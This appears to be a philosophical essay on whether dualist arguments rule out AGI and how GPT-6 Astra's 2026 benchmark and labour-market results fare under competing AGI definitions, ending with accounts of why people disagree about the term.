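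Whether *consciousness* is non-physical has no bearing on whether general AI is possible, unless one's definition of AGI requires consciousness. Otherwise, to rule out AGI, a dualist must also claim that *intelligence itself* is non-physical. Descartes and the Vatican make this claim, but Chalmers doesn't. Even then, as Turing's elephant example shows, the dualist needs a reason to think that a machine couldn't have the non-physical part.

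Edward Feser defends the extra premise with an argument from the philosopher James Ross. Suppose a calculator has only ever added numbers below 57. Its answers fit addition, but they fit "quaddition" equally well. Quaddition is an operation invented by the philosopher Saul Kripke that matches addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Ross and Feser hold that even all the physical facts about the machine don't settle which operation it is performing. A person who adds is definitely adding, so they conclude that her thought can't be purely physical.

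But Kripke raised the same doubt about people. Someone who has never added a number above 56 has a past that fits both addition and quaddition, and it isn't obvious that anything in her mind rules out quaddition either. Feser replies that we can't coherently deny that our own thoughts have definite meanings, since the denial would itself have to mean something definite. But a physicalist can agree that our thoughts have definite meanings and look for the explanation in how a brain would respond to new cases and how it is connected with the world, and a machine has such responses and connections too.

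If the argument succeeds, it shows that calculators don't really add, but they still give the right totals. A machine could likewise do every job and answer every question without thinking, and it would count as AGI under any definition based on results. To predict that it would get something wrong, a dualist has to claim that the non-physical mind changes what the body does, as Descartes believed. If he was right, some neurons would have to fire when the physical signals reaching them didn't account for it. Nobody has found any that do. Finding one would also be evidence about machines, because a perfect physical copy of a brain might then behave differently from the original.

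## GPT-6 Astra, one system judged by many definitions

The argument about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was mostly about test results, which a dualist and a physicalist can both accept. OpenAI released the model on 3 September. It operates ordinary software through the screen, as a person does. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the model formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court.

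At the launch Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report in which he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said the model to "cross most people's AGI threshold" might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI had used to train Astra, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

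The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, found in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence for his statement. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Brockman used the definition in OpenAI's Charter. But it gives that definition as "systems generally smarter than humans", while the Charter's actual definition concerns economically valuable work.

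Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him as calling the post "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". That phrase better describes OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft, which defined AGI and bound both companies to the definition. Huang's post wasn't binding on anyone, and because it didn't define AGI, nobody can say what evidence would show that he was wrong.

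### Learning new games

Much of the excitement came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to explore each game, work out its rules and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. The benchmark's publisher, ARC Prize, follows François Chollet's approach and defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". People can solve all the games, while the leading models before Astra scored about 1 per cent, according to Forrester.

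ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of scores for Astra, one for each setup it was tested on. Playing a game takes many separate requests to the model. On the standard setup, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes, and the rest of its reasoning disappears after each request. The other setup adds an adapter that keeps this hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations so the model can keep using them.

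| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two figures in most headlines, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different levels of reasoning effort. The adapter adds 45 points at high effort and 36 at maximum effort. The adapter also affects the score more than effort does. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with maximum reasoning and no adapter.

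ARC Prize also counted actions. Before launching the benchmark, it tested about 500 members of the public, and for each level it took the median number of actions among the people who finished. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. This is a fairly demanding comparison because it leaves out everyone who failed to finish. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines could solve the games, and it acknowledges that this didn't happen.

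But efficiency can also be measured in money. The adapter run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they completed, so the same money would have paid for more than 1,000 completed games, far more than the benchmark contains. Astra learns more efficiently than a typical person when measured by actions, but much less efficiently when measured by cost. The definition doesn't specify which measure to use or how to count what a player knew beforehand, and Astra had trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

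Astra's notes are evidence about how it plays. It invented a compact shorthand for each game, recording where objects were, how they affected one another and which changes to make in what order. Block's lookup table has no such rules, so a functionalist should find the notes more informative than the score. Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, called the notes vindicating in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), but he thought the key question was how robust the ability is.

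ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it said a full score would not prove that a system is AGI. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that the benchmark measures one specific part of AGI. He suspects there will never be a single test for AGI because of the "G", which stands for "general".

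### Is the adapter part of the system?

ARC Prize reports both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The standard setup is the same for every company's model, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it.

The case for counting the adapter is strong. It contains no information about the games. The human players also kept their thoughts from one move to the next, and nobody would measure how well a person learns by erasing their thoughts after every move. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system keeps its memories in its parameters, in a scratchpad or in some other way is a detail. A behaviourist would agree, and a functionalist could too, provided that the stored reasoning does the job that memory does in a person.

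On the other hand, deciding what to write down is also a useful ability, and it is a weakness that Astra lost more than a third of the marks on the standard setup even at maximum effort. But the standard setup also stores notes and returns them, so every score on the benchmark measures a model together with some kind of memory.

One could count as part of the system anything that carries over unchanged to the next task. The adapter would then count, since it can manage any long conversation, but a maze-solving program that an engineer added for one game would not. ARC Prize also tried a setup in which Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. Those programs are Astra's own work, but the human players had no computer to program, so this result isn't comparable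 with theirs.

The adapter does not give Astra lasting memory. Forrester points out that what the model learns disappears at the end of the run. A person who played the games in March would remember something about them in April, while Astra would have to start again. GPT-5 received a zero for lasting memory in the ten-part score.

The AGI Society raises a similar question about where one system ends and another begins. Within days of the declarations, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more powerful internal model had found the proof, and Astra had put it into a form that a computer could check. The discovery is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do, but it can't count fully towards Astra's generality. If it did, a company could add up the achievements of ten specialised models and call the total AGI.

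Later models have narrowed the gap between the setups. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup, where both models have to rely on their own notes, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The best standard score rose from 63 per cent in early September to 79 per cent two months later. If it keeps rising, the adapted setup will soon make no difference to whether a model passes this test, though it may matter again on a harder one.

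### Conversation, breadth and paid work

The AGI Society compares Astra with a long list of tests that researchers have proposed, from Turing's to recent benchmarks. For Turing's test, it lists only evidence from earlier GPT models. Judges usually took GPT-4.5 for the human in short chats, so Astra would probably pass too, but that is an inference from a different model. The AGI Society also lists only evidence from earlier GPT models for the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to originate something that its designers can't explain by how they designed it. That test is hard to apply to a neural network. Designers can rarely explain why a network wrote a particular sentence, so the network could pass very easily. But if "it learned to from the training data" counts as an explanation, the network might never pass.

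Levels of AGI, by Meredith Ringel Morris's team at Google DeepMind, rates a system separately on how many tasks it can do and how well it does them. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. To count as competent AGI, a system must reach the median on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks. Morris's team thought this level came closest to what people usually mean by AGI.

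OpenAI's published results don't show where Astra falls on this scale, because they are shares of problems solved rather than percentiles. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6 per cent on a test of operating a computer and 41.4 per cent on a test of automating office work. The office score would be good if skilled adults solved 30 per cent of the same problems, but poor if they solved 90 per cent. Finding Astra's percentile would require giving the problems to a sample of skilled adults, as Burnell and colleagues recommend.

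For paid work, the most direct evidence is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent initially met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic lists about 21 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 41.3 per cent for its own Claude Fable 5.2.

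The index doesn't set a threshold for AGI, but the Charter requires a system to outperform people at "most" economically valuable work, which suggests more than half. Astra is well short of that and Claude Fable 5.2 is fairly close. Even a score of 60 per cent would not show that a system meets the Charter's definition, because freelance projects have a clear brief and a finished product, unlike the work of a nurse, a manager or a teacher, and because matching a professional is easier than outperforming one.

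Marcus prefers ten tasks from a bet he made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher and former OpenAI employee. They include following a new film and explaining its characters' motives, learning almost any new video game within hours, and writing long, bug-free programs from a plain description. Three much harder tasks require a Pulitzer-quality book, an Oscar-quality screenplay and a Nobel-quality discovery, each with little or no human help. The AGI Society reports that Marcus and Brundage regard eight successes as strong evidence of generality. On the day of Astra's launch, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten.

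A commenter on Marcus and Brundage's bet objected that the three hardest tasks go beyond AGI, since very few people could do any of them. The threshold of eight tasks supports the objection, because a machine that did all seven of the others would still need at least one achievement that most intelligent people never manage. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November is probably the best candidate so far for the discovery, but Levent Alpöge guided Claude's approach, so the judges would have to decide how much help counts as "little".

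Forrester, a research and advisory firm, accuses Marcus of unfairly raising his standard for AGI. He helped write the ten-part definition of 2025, then turned to a harder list of ten tasks when Astra appeared. The list is older than that definition, so Marcus didn't invent it to exclude Astra. But a machine could meet one of his standards and fail the other, so he should explain which one he means by AGI.

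Forrester calls Astra AGI, using criteria it published in August 2025. It defined AGI as software that autonomously pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. It judges Astra good at building tools, barely able to teach itself, and weakest at collaboration. Forrester was fair to publish its criteria a year in advance, but the first of its four stages, "competent" AGI, requires only effective work "within a specific domain under close supervision". That drops two requirements of Forrester's own definition, autonomy and the breadth that "general" refers to.

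| Test or definition | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's test | Judges can't tell it from a person | Never tested, though an earlier GPT model did well | Probably passes |
| ARC Prize's definition | Learns any human skill as efficiently as people do | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, with other skills never tested | Passes for these games if the adapter counts |
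| Levels of AGI, "competent" | Matches the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks | Never tested against a broad sample of skilled adults | Unknown |
| The Charter, judged by the Remote Labor Index | Better than people at most paid work | About 21% of freelance projects | Fails |
| Marcus–Brundage tasks | Eight of ten | No success that Marcus knew of | Not met |
| Forrester's first stage | Learns, collaborates and builds tools under supervision | Good at tools, weaker at the rest | Passes, according to Forrester |
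| Wozniak's coffee test | Makes coffee in an unfamiliar house | Never tested | Unknown |

Some of these verdicts could change with more testing of Astra. A survey of skilled adults would settle the Levels of AGI row, and a week of chats would settle Turing's. Other verdicts depend on how one reads the threshold, which more testing would not resolve.

### Whether better evidence would bring agreement

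The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares AGI to the San Francisco Bay Area, a real place whose edges matter more as one gets close. Someone planning a visit from London doesn't need to know its exact boundary, but someone driving there from Sacramento might reasonably wonder whether Vacaville counts. The bay itself exists regardless of how people define the region, but planners and statisticians have drawn the region's outer edge in different places for different purposes.

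On this view, people argue about Astra because it is near the edge of the category, and the argument will fade once machines are well inside it. Better evidence would help by showing where a system falls. Brockman's remark that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross the threshold fits this view well.

Irving's comparison works only if the different definitions describe roughly the same region. Astra seems to be well inside the region by one definition and well outside it by another, rather than on the edge of a shared one. It learned unfamiliar games in half as many moves as a typical person, but satisfactorily completed only about a fifth of the freelance projects. The best reason to think the definitions will eventually agree is that the top scores on ARC-AGI-3 and the Remote Labor Index both rose from almost nothing to a large share of the marks over roughly the same year.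 If future models pass every test within a few months of the first, the comparison will have been a good one.

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some concepts, such as art and democracy, are "essentially contested", which means that people who use them properly will go on disagreeing about how to apply them. People use such a concept as praise, and it has several parts that they can reasonably rank differently. One person may care most about elections and another about equality, and both can call the arrangement they prefer more democratic without misusing the word. A June 2026 paper applied the idea to AGI.

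AGI meets several of Gallie's conditions. People usually mean it as praise when they call a machine generally intelligent, and they rank learning, breadth and usefulness differently. Gallie also expected people to know that others dispute their usage, and Brockman admits that people have their own definitions. AGI fits less well with Gallie's condition that everyone should accept the authority of some original example. The human mind is the obvious candidate, but LeCun denies that it is general.

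If Gallie's account applies, better evidence will improve the argument without ending it. Marcus and Brockman could agree on every score in the table and still disagree about which rows matter most. But people who disagree about what art is nearly all accept that Rembrandt produced some. Similarly, a machine that did well by every definition could win general agreement even if people never agreed on which definition was right. On Gallie's account, we should therefore expect lasting disagreement about the criteria and about mixed cases such as Astra, but not necessarily about every machine.

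Siegler is more cynical, arguing that AGI has become a marketing term and OpenAI might as well take advantage of it. No contract depends on the term now, and he quotes Brockman describing AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* makes a similar complaint about Huang. The Next Web reports that Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in February 2026, and Nvidia expects to sell many more of the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra.

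If the word only serves marketing, declarations of AGI should follow commercial interests and depend little on test results. Huang's record fits this prediction well. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, reported an earlier declaration in March, when the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was about 1 per cent. Huang's verdict was the same when the best score was 99.9 per cent. According to the news site AInauten, he also said on an earnings call that Nvidia had "achieved AGI", then called the milestone "senseless".

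Marketing explains other people's statements less well. OpenAI's official posts about the launch listed benchmarks and didn't mention AGI, though the company had as much to gain from the word as Brockman did. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay that called for extreme caution and predicted voluntary slowdowns. The four academics who declared in Nature that AGI had arrived, unlike Huang, were not selling chips. The Next Web also acknowledges that having a motive to make a claim doesn't make it false.

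Investors hardly reacted to the September declarations. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports economists' view that if AI were about to cause explosive growth, real interest rates should be rising. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and companies that expect high returns want to borrow more. But interest rates reflect expected growth rather than belief in AGI. An investor could think Astra is generally intelligent and still expect employers to take twenty years to use it well.

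A machine that passed every test in the table would help decide between the three accounts. If Irving is right, the argument would largely end. If Gallie is right, people would accept that machine and keep arguing about less well-rounded ones. If "AGI" is mainly an advertising term, companies would probably have dropped it by then, because claiming AGI no longer helps sell a model once several rivals can do the same.
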